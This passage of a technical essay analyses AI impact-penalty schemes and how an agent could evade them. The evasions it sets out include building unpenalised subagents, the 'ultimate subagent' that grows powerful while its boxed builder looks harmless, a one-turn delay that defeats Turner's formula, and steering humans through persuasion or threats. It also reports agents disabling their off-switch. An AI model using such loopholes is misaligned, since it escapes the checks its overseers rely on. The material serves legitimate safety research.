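This protection fails if the designers base the rollout on some other policy. Suppose they imagine the agent patrolling the corridor instead of standing still. The agent can then program the subagent to preserve the agent's attainable utility while the agent patrols, but to act without restriction if the agent ever does anything else. By standing still, the agent immediately frees the subagent. Armstrong concludes that designers should use the same policy for the baseline and the rollout.

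The rollout also has to be long enough. Krakovna and colleagues point out that Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step and so miss any effect that comes after it. A subagent that stayed idle until after that step would presumably cause no penalty. Naiff and Goel list choosing a long enough window among the unsolved problems of this baseline.

If the inaction rollouts run indefinitely, the only penalty left is for building the subagent. That penalty compares a future with the subagent to one without it. In effect, the agent has replaced its stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts just before it built the subagent. A commenter objected that the two baselines differ in general. Armstrong answered that they coincide here because the agent does nothing after building the subagent.

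### The short corridor and the long one

The inaction baseline doesn't collapse when the agent stands still, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has done. Nothing in the button world moves unless a robot moves it, so the baseline value of the agent's attainable utility stays at $\gamma^8$, or 0.66. Consider first a penalty on gains only:

$$D = \max\bigl(0,\; V(s) - \gamma^{8}\bigr).$$

The agent incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least eight steps from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes directly beside the red one. An agent that takes it passes through every distance from seven steps to one, and with a discount factor of 0.95, the penalties for those seven positions total about 1.09. If $\lambda$ is 1, that is more than the blue button is worth. A longer corridor takes 28 turns but stays at least eight steps from the red button. The agent that takes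 it receives a reward of $0.95^{28}$, or about 0.24, with no penalty.

A subagent can take the short corridor, in nine turns. If the agent needs $b$ turns to build it, the reward is $\gamma^{b+9}$, so building pays whenever

$$b + 9 < 28,$$

that is, whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns. With ten turns of building, the reward is $0.95^{19}$, or about 0.38, against 0.24 for the long walk.

When the subagent is next to the red button, its attainable utility for $R$ is 0.95 because it could press the button in one move. But the penalty depends on the builder's attainable utility, which is 0.66 because the builder is still at the start, eight steps away. Armstrong calls such a penalty "indexical". An *agent-indexed penalty* is defined by what one particular agent could do, and it doesn't apply to any other machine, however closely connected. Adding the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty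 would require a definition of "subagent", which runs into the problem of the boulder.

The agent can't keep full control of the subagent, though. Suppose the agent could shout "go south!" when the subagent is beside the red button, and the subagent would obey. Shouting would then be the agent's best way to pursue $R$. Its attainable utility would jump to 0.95, and it would incur a penalty even if it never shouted. For the short corridor to carry no penalty, the subagent must ignore such orders.

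The agent may even do better with a subagent than with any plan it could carry out itself. Without the one-way door, the last part of the long corridor brings the agent within eight steps of the red button, with a clear path to it. The agent then incurs some penalty whichever way it walks to the blue button, but none if it builds a subagent and stays at home. Even if building the subagent incurred a small penalty, it could still be the way to complete the task with the smallest penalty. A penalty intended to limit the agent's power would then encourage it to build a powerful subagent.

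### From what the agent could do to what anyone does

Even a subagent that ignores orders is somewhat restricted under the inaction baseline. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that nobody can get through without stepping on it. If the agent builds a subagent programmed to go that way, the agent's best plan for $R$ is to wait. The agent's attainable utility rises towards 1 as the subagent approaches the button, and so does the penalty. To avoid this, the subagent has to take the long corridor. That can still be better than the agent walking there itself, because without the one-way door the agent would incur a penalty even in the long corridor.

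Armstrong makes the remaining restriction clearer by changing the auxiliary reward. Suppose $R$ gives a reward only if a robot spends an odd number of turns on the red button. The subagent only has to avoid collecting this reward, so it can walk straight across the button, pausing for one extra turn to make the number even. The agent cannot do the same, although the outcome would be identical, because it must also avoid becoming able to collect the reward. Its attainable utility rises as it approaches the button, since it becomes better able to stop there for a single turn.

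The same result holds in general, and the proof is short. Let $v(s, \pi, \rho)$ be the reward $R$ that results if, from state $s$, the builder follows policy $\pi$ and the subagent follows policy $\rho$. Let $\sigma(\pi)$ be the subagent's programmed response to $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the builder really follows. Then

$$v\bigl(s, \hat\pi, \sigma(\hat\pi)\bigr) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} v\bigl(s, \pi, \sigma(\pi)\bigr) \;\le\; \max_{\pi,\rho} v(s, \pi, \rho).$$

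The left quantity is the amount of $R$ that the two robots actually collect. The middle quantity is the builder's attainable utility, given how the subagent would respond. The right quantity is the amount of $R$ the pair could collect if both pursued it. When the subagent passes beside the red button in the original example, these values are 0, 0.66 and 0.95.

The penalty acts on the middle quantity. If it keeps that quantity from rising above 0.66, the left one can't rise above 0.66 either, but the penalty doesn't limit the right one. Attainable utility preservation then works much like the "twenty billion questions" with a short list of questions, because it limits what happens to certain variables in the world but no longer limits power over them. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that every attempt to gain power would disturb their billions of variables, but a designer who picks a few auxiliary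 rewards to measure the agent's abilities has no particular reason to expect the same of those rewards.

### Why limits on losing power hold

The same inequality shows that a subagent can't help its builder evade a penalty for *losing* power. If the penalty keeps the middle quantity at or above some level, the right one must be at or above that level too, because it is at least as large.

In Armstrong's example, the red button is 15 steps from the agent, which gives an attainable utility of $0.95^{15}$, or about 0.46. The penalty applies to any fall below that. The agent can still send a subagent down a short corridor to the blue button. The agent itself waits at the start with its abilities intact, and the pair has lost nothing, so this is not another evasion.

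The constraint has a visible effect if the spare parts include no legs, because the agent must then give up its own legs to build a subagent that can walk. Without legs, the agent can't reach the red button, so its attainable utility falls from 0.46 to 0. An independent subagent could make up for this loss only by reaching the button itself within 15 turns, and the builder incurs a penalty if it doesn't. But the button gives a reward only once, so a subagent that reaches it in time uses it up. The builder's attainable utility is then 0 from that point on, and it incurs a penalty on every turn.

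An obedient subagent avoids the problem. The builder has no legs, but its attainable utility stays up because it could order the subagent to the red button at any time. It can then order the subagent to the blue button instead. So the builder benefits from controlling its subagent when the penalty is for losing power, and from not controlling it when the penalty is for gaining power.

Relative reachability penalises only lost options, so with an inaction baseline a subagent doesn't neutralise it. Naiff and Goel accept this but add that the penalty doesn't stop anyone from gaining power, and that enough power makes it weak anyway. A very powerful agent has so many possible actions that it can have an enormous impact and still keep all its options open. For example, a robot that could remake any vase exactly would incur almost no penalty for smashing one.

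A subagent undermines the limit on gains, the half of Turner and colleagues' penalty that they included to discourage moves such as evading shutdown. Armstrong remarks that, for the purposes of low impact, it would have been better if a subagent undermined the limit on losses instead, since an AI that makes itself weaker is rarely a danger.

### Satisfying both limits at once

Since Turner and colleagues' formula penalises both gains and losses, a subagent has to meet two conditions. The amount of $R$ that anyone actually collects must stay at or below the baseline level, and the builder must always be *able* to bring it up to that level. Armstrong compares this to a person who wants to carry little cash but still be able to get it, and who can therefore spend the cash and keep a bank card.

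In the button world, suppose the agent could originally have reached the red button in eight turns, and has since given its only legs to the subagent. The subagent stays within eight squares of the red button and is programmed to arrive in exactly eight turns if the builder orders it there. The builder's attainable utility is then $\gamma^8$, as it was at the start, so the penalty is zero. The subagent only has to obey this order and can otherwise do its own work.

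Armstrong describes an extreme case, the "ultimate subagent", in which the original agent is shut in a box inside a large, capable machine. The machine is committed to obeying the boxed agent, but only under circumstances that will never arise. The boxed agent's attainable utility is at the level the penalty requires, while the surrounding machine, which is more or less the original agent with fewer restrictions, can become arbitrarily powerful.

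Whether an AI could do this outside a toy world is less certain. A realistic penalty would have many auxiliary rewards, and the subagent would have to keep its builder's prospects for each of them near the baseline. Armstrong argues that a human has already found programs that work in simple cases, and that a powerful AI would have far more actions to choose from and an intelligent subagent to make fine adjustments. He also argues that the penalty doesn't have to be zero. Almost anything useful an AI does will change its attainable utilities a little, so a subagent only has to cause less penalty than the alternatives.

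The second reply is more persuasive because it doesn't require perfection. The first relies on the lack of a proof that evasion is impossible, which is weak evidence that it is possible. Armstrong thinks the argument is most open to criticism on whether the agent could build the machine step by step without triggering the penalty. Because Armstrong designed all these subagents by hand, they show that the loophole exists, but not that an agent trained with such a penalty would find it.

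A commenter who had summarised the teleporter post for a newsletter doubted that a subagent would escape the penalty so easily. The commenter suggested that when agents can build subagents, an agent's ability to achieve a goal might consist mostly of its ability to build a subagent for that goal. If a machine for a single goal is easier to build than a general one, then spending effort on a powerful general machine could reduce the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary reward, and the penalty would be high. The commenter also didn't see why a subagent would be only mildly restricted if it had to keep its builder's attainable utilities constant.

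Armstrong answered that the subagent shares the builder's goal, including the penalty, but that the penalty refers only to the builder. The subagent can therefore keep the penalty low by helping or weakening the builder as needed, without limiting itself. This explains why the restriction is mild once the subagent is running. It doesn't fully settle whether building the subagent would be worth the parts and time, which would depend on how scarce they were.

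### The results by penalty and baseline

| Penalty | What it limits | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does the subagent neutralise the penalty, with the stepwise inaction baseline? | And with the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | The agent's loss of options | Yes | Yes | No |
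| Attainable utility preservation | The agent's gain or loss of ability | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The stepwise column assumes that there are no rollouts. With inaction rollouts of unlimited length, the last column applies instead.

Building a subagent is easy under the "twenty billion questions" because a robot sitting in a workshop changes almost nothing the questions cover. Once built, the subagent doesn't help the agent evade the penalty, because its effects count in full. Relative reachability permits building because an extra robot doesn't have to make any state unreachable. Only attainable utility preservation makes building difficult, since a new robot normally makes its builder more capable. Armstrong therefore writes "probably" for building under that measure, and "mostly" in the last column because the limit on losing power survives.

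According to Armstrong, the results undermine the intent of attainable utility preservation much more than that of relative reachability. The two have the same formal structure, since both calculate how well the agent could do if it pursued some goal as well as possible. The results differ because only attainable utility preservation penalises gains. Relative reachability would have the same weakness if designers changed it to penalise gains in reachability as well as losses.

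### The same evasion without a subagent

Armstrong ultimately does not think subagents are the underlying problem. The penalties depend on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce them by restricting its future options. The robot that disables its ability to turn before it walks past the red button does this without a subagent.

A later post in Armstrong's series describes a case where the restriction is only temporary. The agent can reach the blue button in eight steps by a direct route that passes near the red button, or in 46 steps by a route that mostly stays away from it. The agent incurs penalties on both routes because its attainable utility changes along the way. But suppose it can first make itself unable to move south, toward the red button, for a certain number of turns. It incurs one penalty for this at the start and can then take the direct route without any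 more, because while the restriction lasts, getting closer to the red button does not help it reach the button any sooner. With a suitable discount factor and restriction length, this plan beats both of the others.

An agent that would sacrifice something to limit its own later choices is called *time-inconsistent*. People usually do this because they expect to be tempted, like someone who gives away their cigarettes before a difficult week. Armstrong's robot faces no such temptation. It would never prefer to go south, so it gives up only actions it was not going to take.

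Armstrong traces this to the maximisation inside the penalty, which imagines the agent choosing the best possible policy for $R$. If the agent removes an option from that choice, the maximum can fall, changing the penalty although nothing else in the world has changed. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world, not on the agent's options, gives the agent no such reason to limit itself. Even this can fail, because one can describe the same restriction either as a shorter list of actions or as a new state in which some actions have no effect. Under the second description, the agent is formally consistent but still has a reason to put itself into that state.

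An agent can use a subagent to adjust its restrictions on itself very finely, which is why Armstrong uses subagents as the main illustration. Using a subagent also makes the restrictions more dangerous. An agent that has disabled its own ability to turn can't press the red button while the restriction lasts, and a designer might be happy with that. But if the agent hands an ability to a subagent that no longer takes orders, the ability still exists, and the penalty doesn't apply to the subagent.

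## Attempts to repair the penalty

To evade the penalty, the agent builds a subagent without changing its own attainable utility and then does nothing, which incurs no penalty under a stepwise baseline. Most proposed repairs try to heavily penalize building the subagent, because the penalty has little effect once the subagent is running.

Raising the penalty's weight $\lambda$ doesn't help. A reader of Armstrong's posts suggested that it might, if designers started with a high weight and lowered it cautiously. Armstrong answered that the agent has the potential to build a subagent from the start. The penalty is supposed to stop the agent from turning that potential into actual power, but the agent can do so while the measured penalty is zero, and the weighted penalty is then zero for any $\lambda$.

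### Auxiliary rewards that a subagent would collect

In a 2020 discussion with Armstrong, Krakovna thought the stepwise baseline was hardly worth analysing without rollouts. In the version of the button world they were discussing, the agent incurred no penalty for building the subagent, even with inaction rollouts, because the auxiliary reward counted only the agent's own press of the red button and the subagent never went near that button. If the reward had counted anybody's press and the subagent had pressed the button, the rollout would have included that press and the agent would have been penalised for it in advance.

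An agent can avoid the penalty only by building subagents that collect none of the auxiliary rewards, so Krakovna proposes choosing rewards that a subagent can hardly avoid collecting. One example is a reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. If nothing else in the world changes, the world stays in that state when no subagent is built. A subagent would make it leave that state at least once, so the two futures differ and the agent is penalized for building the subagent.

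Armstrong objected, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which Armstrong suspects is impossible. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to identify the starting state and needn't tell the other states apart. Krakovna seems right, and the repair avoids the problem of robots and boulders.

The example reward doesn't distinguish building a subagent from taking a harmless step. Suppose it gives 1 for every turn on which the world is not in its starting state. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent still in the starting state can attain 19, because it can leave on the next turn, and an agent that has already left can attain 20. Building a busy subagent therefore makes a difference of 1, but so does taking one step to the left and stopping there. After that step, the world is outside the starting state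 whether or not the agent builds a subagent, so this reward adds nothing to the penalty for building one. Krakovna offered it only to show that suitable rewards exist. A set of rewards that penalized subagents more than footsteps would have to cover the things subagents do and harmless acts don't, and somebody would have to identify those things.

Armstrong's other, stronger reply is that the penalty for building a subagent only has to be lower than the penalty for the alternatives, not zero. Designers will set the penalty's weight low enough to allow some useful acts, and building a subagent might still be penalized less than any safe way of doing the task.

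Krakovna agreed that this is the right comparison, but gave a reason it might favour the subagent. When a car is on a winding road and doing nothing means a crash, a stepwise baseline with rollouts counts each turn of the wheel as a large impact. An agent that builds a subagent effectively moves to an inaction baseline, and so avoids these repeated penalties for ordinary careful driving. Krakovna considered this a general fault of inaction rollouts that needs fixing anyway. Until it is fixed, rollouts increase the penalty both for building a subagent and for acting without one.

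### Penalising the agent for getting better at its own task

Turner proposed a more radical change in 2020, with superhuman agents in mind. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. The ability to earn this reward is a fairly good proxy for power, since an agent with money, allies and spare computers is hard to switch off. But the penalty measures only the agent's ability to survive, not its ability to do its real task. A clever enough agent might therefore become far better at that task while its measured ability to survive stayed the same, for instance by building a machine that holds it back whenever it tries to survive.

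Turner therefore made them the same. The auxiliary reward becomes the task reward $R$ itself, on the reasoning that an agent seeks power in order to do better at its own goal. After several adjustments, the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(V_a - V_\varnothing,\; 0\bigr)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $V_a$ is the task reward the agent can expect from the next state if it takes action $a$ now, and $V_\varnothing$ is the same quantity if it does nothing. Their difference is the gain in ability. It leaves out the action's immediate reward, so the agent can collect reward without penalty as long as it doesn't become better able to collect more. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if taking whatever reward is immediately available is safe. Taking the maximum of the difference and zero removes the penalty for losing ability. Turner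 didn't want to discourage such losses because a mild plan usually means passing up better opportunities.

The denominator is what the agent would lose by wasting a turn. Without it, the penalty would shrink as the agent became more capable, because a superhuman agent can nearly always get most of what it wants, so its attainable utility hardly changes. Suppose the robot from the vase example now has shelving the vase as its actual task, with a discount factor of 0.9 and three steps to go. Starting at once gives $V_a = 0.81$ and waiting gives $V_\varnothing = 0.73$, so starting at once gains 0.08. A wasted turn would reduce its attainable utility from 0.73 to 0.66, a loss of 0.07. The ratio is about 1.1, so the penalty for this step is slightly more than $\lambda$. The penalty would be the same with a hundred steps to go, although the gain would then be tiny. In effect, the formula penalizes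 the agent for following its best plan too closely.

One might object that the agent doesn't maximise $R$. It maximises $R$ minus a penalty, so perhaps its ability to do that could soar while its ability to achieve $R$ stayed flat. Turner's answer is a short inequality. The penalty is never negative, so on every step the penalised reward is at most $R$, and therefore

$$V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s) \le V_R(s)$$

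in every state, where the left side is the most penalised reward the agent can expect. The agent can't get more of what it really pursues than its measured ability allows. A subagent that permanently holds down the builder's ability to achieve $R$ also holds down what the builder can gain from having it, so there would be little reason to build it. This blocks the trick in which the subagent only pretends to leave its builder's abilities alone. Turner did note that the left side can still rise until it meets the right.

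Turner tested the formula on the off-switch puzzle. The earlier agent, which did not use rollouts, disabled its switch and finished the level whenever $\lambda$ was at most 1. That threshold was partly an accident, because reaching the goal ends the level and eliminates every auxiliary prospect, which incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$ against a reward of 1. The new formula does not penalize finishing the level, but it does penalize the agent for pursuing its best plan on the way there. The new agent resisted correction only when $\lambda$ was at most 0.125.

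The range of dangerous weights is therefore much smaller, but we can't tell from the puzzle whether the agent is still useful outside that range. The agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so a mild, competent agent would behave exactly like one that the penalty has paralysed. Krakovna suspected the agent was paralysed, arguing that setting the task reward directly against a penalty on the same reward would probably produce an agent that either does nothing or maximises the reward, depending on $\lambda$.

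Krakovna also thought the formula gave up the original purpose of avoiding side effects. In Krakovna's example, an AI in a biology laboratory has the task of designing new viruses. The formula penalizes the AI for reading a textbook, because reading makes it better at designing viruses, but not for accidentally releasing a virus, which might kill most people without making the AI any better at its task.

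Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager who must make plenty of paperclips but will be fired for increasing the factory's capacity. Turner argued that such a manager could still plan ahead and deal with breakdowns, and that most people would understand the instruction. The researcher Rohin Shah doubted that it was so clear, asking whether repairing a machine, making the staff work longer hours or finding a better source of steel would count as increasing capacity. Turner conceded that the equations didn't work as well as hoped, but not that the idea was empty. In a note added later, Turner rejected a premise of the proposal, that a reward function specifies the goal of the system trained on it. If that is right, the formula and its loopholes describe an idealised agent that maximises the formula, and a trained system may neither follow the formula nor exploit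 its loopholes.

### Building on time or one turn late

There is a counterexample even for the idealised agent. A forum user called Ofer first raised the problem, and Armstrong worked out the details. Once the subagent is running, the builder stands still and incurs no penalty, as before. To avoid a penalty for building the subagent as well, Armstrong has the subagent hold its builder back for a single turn.

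Suppose the subagent takes $N$ turns to build, and the agent writes the subagent's program first. If the subagent is finished on time, after $N$ turns, it restrains the agent for one turn and then maximises $R$. If it is finished one turn late, it starts maximising $R$ immediately. Whether the agent works or pauses on a given turn during construction, the subagent therefore starts maximising $R$ at the same time. Both futures contain the same amount of $R$, so $V_a = V_\varnothing$ and the gain in ability is zero.

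In the long corridor, for example, a subagent with this program would press the blue button on turn 14 instead of turn 13, whether or not the agent pauses. The delay lowers the reward only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49, and the subagent incurs no penalty. Turner's inequality still holds in this example, because the subagent restrains its builder only briefly and never has to keep $V_R$ low permanently.

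The tie does cause a problem in the final version of Turner's formula. If pausing is as good as anything else the agent could do, the agent loses nothing by wasting a turn, and the denominator is zero. In that case Turner has the agent do nothing, which would interrupt the construction, and after one pause the tie is gone. So the counterexample works unchanged against the versions with a simpler denominator. Against the final version it has to be modified, perhaps by adding a slightly better option that the builder keeps open and never takes. Turner didn't use this defence, and listed the counterexample as an unsolved problem.

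Armstrong's counterexample didn't discourage Turner much. People had announced several fatal flaws in attainable utility preservation before, and each had turned out to be a fixable design choice. This flaw had survived all the other improvements, which Turner took as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder to fix. Armstrong, after years of building and breaking impact measures, suspected that they all fail for a common reason, but admitted being unable to say what it was. Armstrong also granted, in Turner's favour, that this counterexample had been harder to find than usual and that the limit on losing power had unexpectedly survived. Neither track record proves much, but a repair that has to measure exactly what one turn of inaction would change gives the agent a very precise condition to meet, and Armstrong's program meets it by delaying one turn.

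### Whether impact needs an account of responsibility

Another possible repair is to delete the do-nothing term from Turner and colleagues' formula. Koen Holtman, the computing scientist and systems architect who wrote *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, considered this in a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post because the loophole seemed to come mainly from that term.

The penalty for each auxiliary reward is then $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the amount the agent could attain, with nothing subtracted. The agent can now be penalized even for doing nothing. If a subagent is about to press the red button, the agent can attain that reward just by waiting, so it is penalized. But it is also penalized if a person is about to press the button. Holtman concluded that the agent would have a reason to stop any human from becoming too good at achieving $R_i$. Turner thought this overstated, because an agent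 that sees the whole world would stop people only from actually pursuing the reward. For an agent with a partial view, Turner found the modification "a pretty decent idea". Even on Turner's reading, an agent that sees the whole world would still hold some people back to improve its own score, which is undesirable.

Holtman thought the problem was that the penalty doesn't distinguish humans from subagents. In Holtman's example, a couple's son walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including the boy's age, and people have developed complicated rules for settling such cases. Holtman was impressed by how well compact measures worked in simple worlds, but expected that a robust measure for a complex world would have to include some specific facts about that world.

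Turner disagreed on both points, saying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility was a "red herring". The best argument for this view rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If that is true, a designer only needs to ensure that the AI never has a reason to gain power, because then it has no reason to create a powerful helper either. The designer doesn't need to trace responsibility for a broken vase back through a child to a parent, or to write down human rules of accountability. Those rules are vague, disputed and probably about as hard to specify as human values, and low-impact methods were meant to avoid specifying those values.

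In a later discussion, Turner said that using impact measures to prevent catastrophic power-seeking should not require knowledge of what people care about, but that using them to prevent ordinary side effects eventually would. People value pigeons and cats differently, and a vase on the far side of the planet may have no bearing on what the agent can do. Holtman agreed that agents tend to seek power, but thought this becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seekers with different goals share a world, so a model would need at least two players. Turner thought the minimal design could leave out the other players, as long as the AI gained little power for itself.

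Subagents complicate the words "for itself". Turner's argument would make responsibility unnecessary if a penalty could count the power that an agent creates and then gives up control of. In Armstrong's examples, penalties fail to count that power, which supports Holtman's diagnosis. The examples don't show that Holtman's remedy would work, and the story of the boy and the vase is far from a formula.

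Some researchers hope that an AI could learn the missing knowledge. Krakovna wanted to use as little of it as possible but doubted that designers could avoid it entirely, and suggested that agents might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. Naiff and Goel offer no specific repair for subagents, but they suggest training a model on human ratings of how large an impact is. They warn that the model might instead learn to manipulate the check. Human raters would presumably not need a definition of a subagent to blame an AI for its robot, but they would need to know that the AI had built it.

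### What the experiments tested

The original experiments with attainable utility preservation can't settle these questions, because the agent could only move around and push or block what it touched. Turner and colleagues used five small puzzles, each of which let the agent cause one kind of damage: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The full version of the penalty, with rollouts, got the best outcome in all five. An ordinary reward maximiser did so in two and relative reachability in three, although Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to succeed in all five if it used their baseline and a penalty on gains.

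Penalising only losses of power would remove the subagent loophole, but it would also remove the protection in the off-switch case. A subagent neutralises the limit on gaining power and leaves the limit on losing it intact, so a designer might keep only the second limit. Turner and colleagues tested such a version, and it passed every puzzle except the off-switch, the case that had led them to penalise gains in the first place.

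The evidence that attainable utility preservation can scale comes from SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced these worlds and concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to such large, changeable environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. They needed only one randomly generated auxiliary reward, compared with the default of 30 in the small puzzles. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

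Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains why SafeLife was a harder test than the small puzzles. The puzzles were fixed in advance and had one immediate side effect each, whereas SafeLife generates its levels at random, offers many chances to do damage, and lets disturbances spread over time. A disturbance that keeps spreading after the agent has left resembles the cart rolling towards Bob's door, so SafeLife is a fair test of delayed effects. It is also good evidence for Turner's claim that simple measures can scale. But the tasks didn't involve building a second agent, and *SafeLife 1.0* mentions multi-agent play only as a hope for the future.

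No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to have put a penalised agent in a world where it could build another agent. In the 2020 discussions, Turner recommended programming Armstrong's grid worlds as a project for newcomers, and Krakovna believed Armstrong was already working on it. Krakovna also wanted a test without subagents, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, take over the world while doing so, or do nothing. With a good penalty, there would be some weight at which the agent plated the strawberry without taking over the world. With a bad one, raising the weight would switch the agent straight from taking over the world to doing nothing.

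No proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to target the subagent loophole either. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline and lists as one of its advantages that an agent that does nothing receives no penalty. An agent with a subagent exploits this same property. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Its design first rules out unacceptable harm to those affected by the agent's actions, and lets the agent pursue its objective only within that limit. This moves the measurement away from the agent's abilities, as Holtman's criticism would suggest, but it isn't a test of delegation.

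The most developed recent method derived from Turner and colleagues' formula, by Overman and Bayati, might even make matters worse once a subagent exists. It automatically raises the penalty's weight after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones, and they prove that a high enough weight always makes the agent choose its cautious default. This limits harm as long as the default is harmless. If the default is to do nothing and a subagent is already at work, each new harm pushes the builder further towards inaction, which it already planned. The method has a better chance of stopping the builder earlier, when the weaker models that score each action could give the plan to build the robot a bad score, provided they detect what the robot is for.

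## When the intermediary is a human

An AI that cannot build a robot may still be able to message Bob's neighbour Alice, who already has a key and can do most of what a robot could. The standard setting for the impact formulas has one agent and treats everything else, including people, as part of the environment, which is a rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and action. If the agent sends Alice a request and she carries it out, her action is therefore one of the effects of sending the message, just as a vase's fall is an effect of the agent putting it on a conveyor belt.

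The formulas therefore have no term for whether Alice chose freely, though many people would think this affects how much the AI is to blame. She carries the same parcel out of the same house whether the AI lies to her, pays her or answers her truthfully. If she is equally quick in each case, and would otherwise have stayed at home, the AI receives the same penalty for the parcel's removal. The size of that penalty depends mainly on the baseline.

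### Asking Alice to cut down a tree

Suppose a tree in Alice's garden shades the AI's solar panel, and the AI writes to ask her to cut it down. She does so on the third turn after the AI asks. Without the message, she would have left the tree alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the distance between two states be 1 if the tree is standing in only one of them and 0 otherwise, and let the discount factor be 0.95.

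**Stepwise baseline, no rollouts.** On the turn when the AI writes to Alice, the tree stands whether it writes or not, and the only difference is an unread message. On the turn when the tree falls, Alice is already sawing, so it falls whatever the AI does on that turn. The penalty is zero throughout. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly to allow for the way people respond to an agent, and it works well for many responses. If a robot moves a chair and somebody later sits in it, the robot shouldn't be penalized for the sitting. But the baseline also exempts everything that people do because the AI asked them to.

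**Stepwise baseline, with rollouts.** Now the AI compares two futures in which it does nothing more, one with the message and one without. Alice goes on behaving as she would in each. With the message the tree is down from the third turn onwards, and the weighting that Krakovna and colleagues use gives a penalty of

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=3}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \gamma^3 \approx 0.86,$$

which the AI pays once, when it writes. A robot that felled the tree immediately would cost it 1. The gap between the two comes from the delay and has nothing to do with Alice's being a person. Nor is it much of a bargain, since any reward the AI gets from the fallen tree also arrives three turns later and shrinks by the same factor.

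But people act more slowly than software, so a short rollout may end before they do anything. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked ahead only to the ninth step, so if Alice promises to do it at the weekend, the AI might well incur no penalty.

**Inaction baseline.** If the AI had never acted, the tree would still be standing. The AI receives no penalty until the tree falls, and then a penalty of 1 on every turn for as long as the difference lasts, for a discounted total of $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, or about 17. If Alice had been planning to fell the tree in the autumn, the penalties would stop then. Until that point, the AI has a reason to offset the damage, perhaps by asking Alice to plant another tree.

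All of these figures depend on the AI's own forecast of what Alice will do. If a message has a 20% chance of getting a tree felled, the penalty with rollouts should be about 0.17. An AI that wrongly puts the chance at 2% gets about a tenth of that penalty. Even the versions that count human responses are therefore inaccurate when the AI predicts those responses badly.

### Clinginess

Rollouts and the inaction baseline penalize the AI for what Alice does with her saw. That seems right, but such a rule also makes the AI's penalty depend on whatever else people do after dealing with it. Turner addressed this problem in *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* (2018), written before attainable utility preservation. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them, which is a form of interference.

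In Turner's example, an AI could light a forest fire, persuade somebody to light it, or set off a long chain of events that ends with somebody lighting it. In each case, the fire happens only if the AI acts. Turner argued that an AI penalized for all three has a reason to take precautions against everyone, because any person's reaction to it might add to its penalty.

Turner's solution treats people as players who make choices of their own. Let $H$ be a human and $M$ the machine, following policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$, and let $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ be the set of side effects that result. The simple rule charges the machine for

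$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) \setminus \text{effects}(\pi_H, \varnothing),$$

that is, for every effect that would be missing if it had done nothing. Under this rule the AI pays for the tree, since an Alice who gets no message leaves it standing. Turner objected that the rule ignores the human's right to change plans in response to the machine. So let $\pi_{H|M}$ be what the human would do after seeing the machine carry out its plan, and use it on both sides:

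$$\text{effects}(\pi_{H|M}, \pi_M) \setminus \text{effects}(\pi_{H|M}, \varnothing).$$

Alice now behaves in both worlds as though she had read the message. She cuts down the tree in both, so its loss doesn't count as a difference between them, and the AI receives no penalty for it.

This version still wrongly penalizes the machine when people build on what it has done. If the machine pushes a vase to the left and the human then decides to break it there, the machine is penalized because the human could not have done so if the machine had never moved. Turner's final version therefore works turn by turn. It compares the machine's plan up to and including each action with the same plan stopped just before that action, and it penalizes only effects that really happen. A machine that knocks a vase off a table and reliably catches it receives no penalty.

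If an AI isn't penalized for side effects that people cause, it has no reason to stop them from acting, but it can escape the penalty by getting them to do the damage, for example through threats. Turner saw this immediately and doubted that it was only a flaw in the formula. Penalizing the AI for all side effects would give it a reason to take away people's autonomy, while exempting the ones people cause relies on people being incorruptible.

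Turner listed other requirements for the solution, and persuadable people make nearly all of them harder to meet. Designers must be able to identify every relevant agent in the world. This runs into the problem of defining subagents and makes it worse, because a robot that counted as an agent would relieve its builder of responsibility for what it did. It must also make sense to ask how each agent would have behaved in other circumstances. For Alice, this means imagining her response to a message that nobody sent. This does little harm if she had her own reasons for felling the tree, but if the message was her reason, the calculation removes the message and still has her fell the tree.

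Turner also assumed, as a simplification, that the AI can predict people perfectly. This makes the accounting exact, but an AI that knows how Alice would react to any sentence can also choose the one that brings the tree down.

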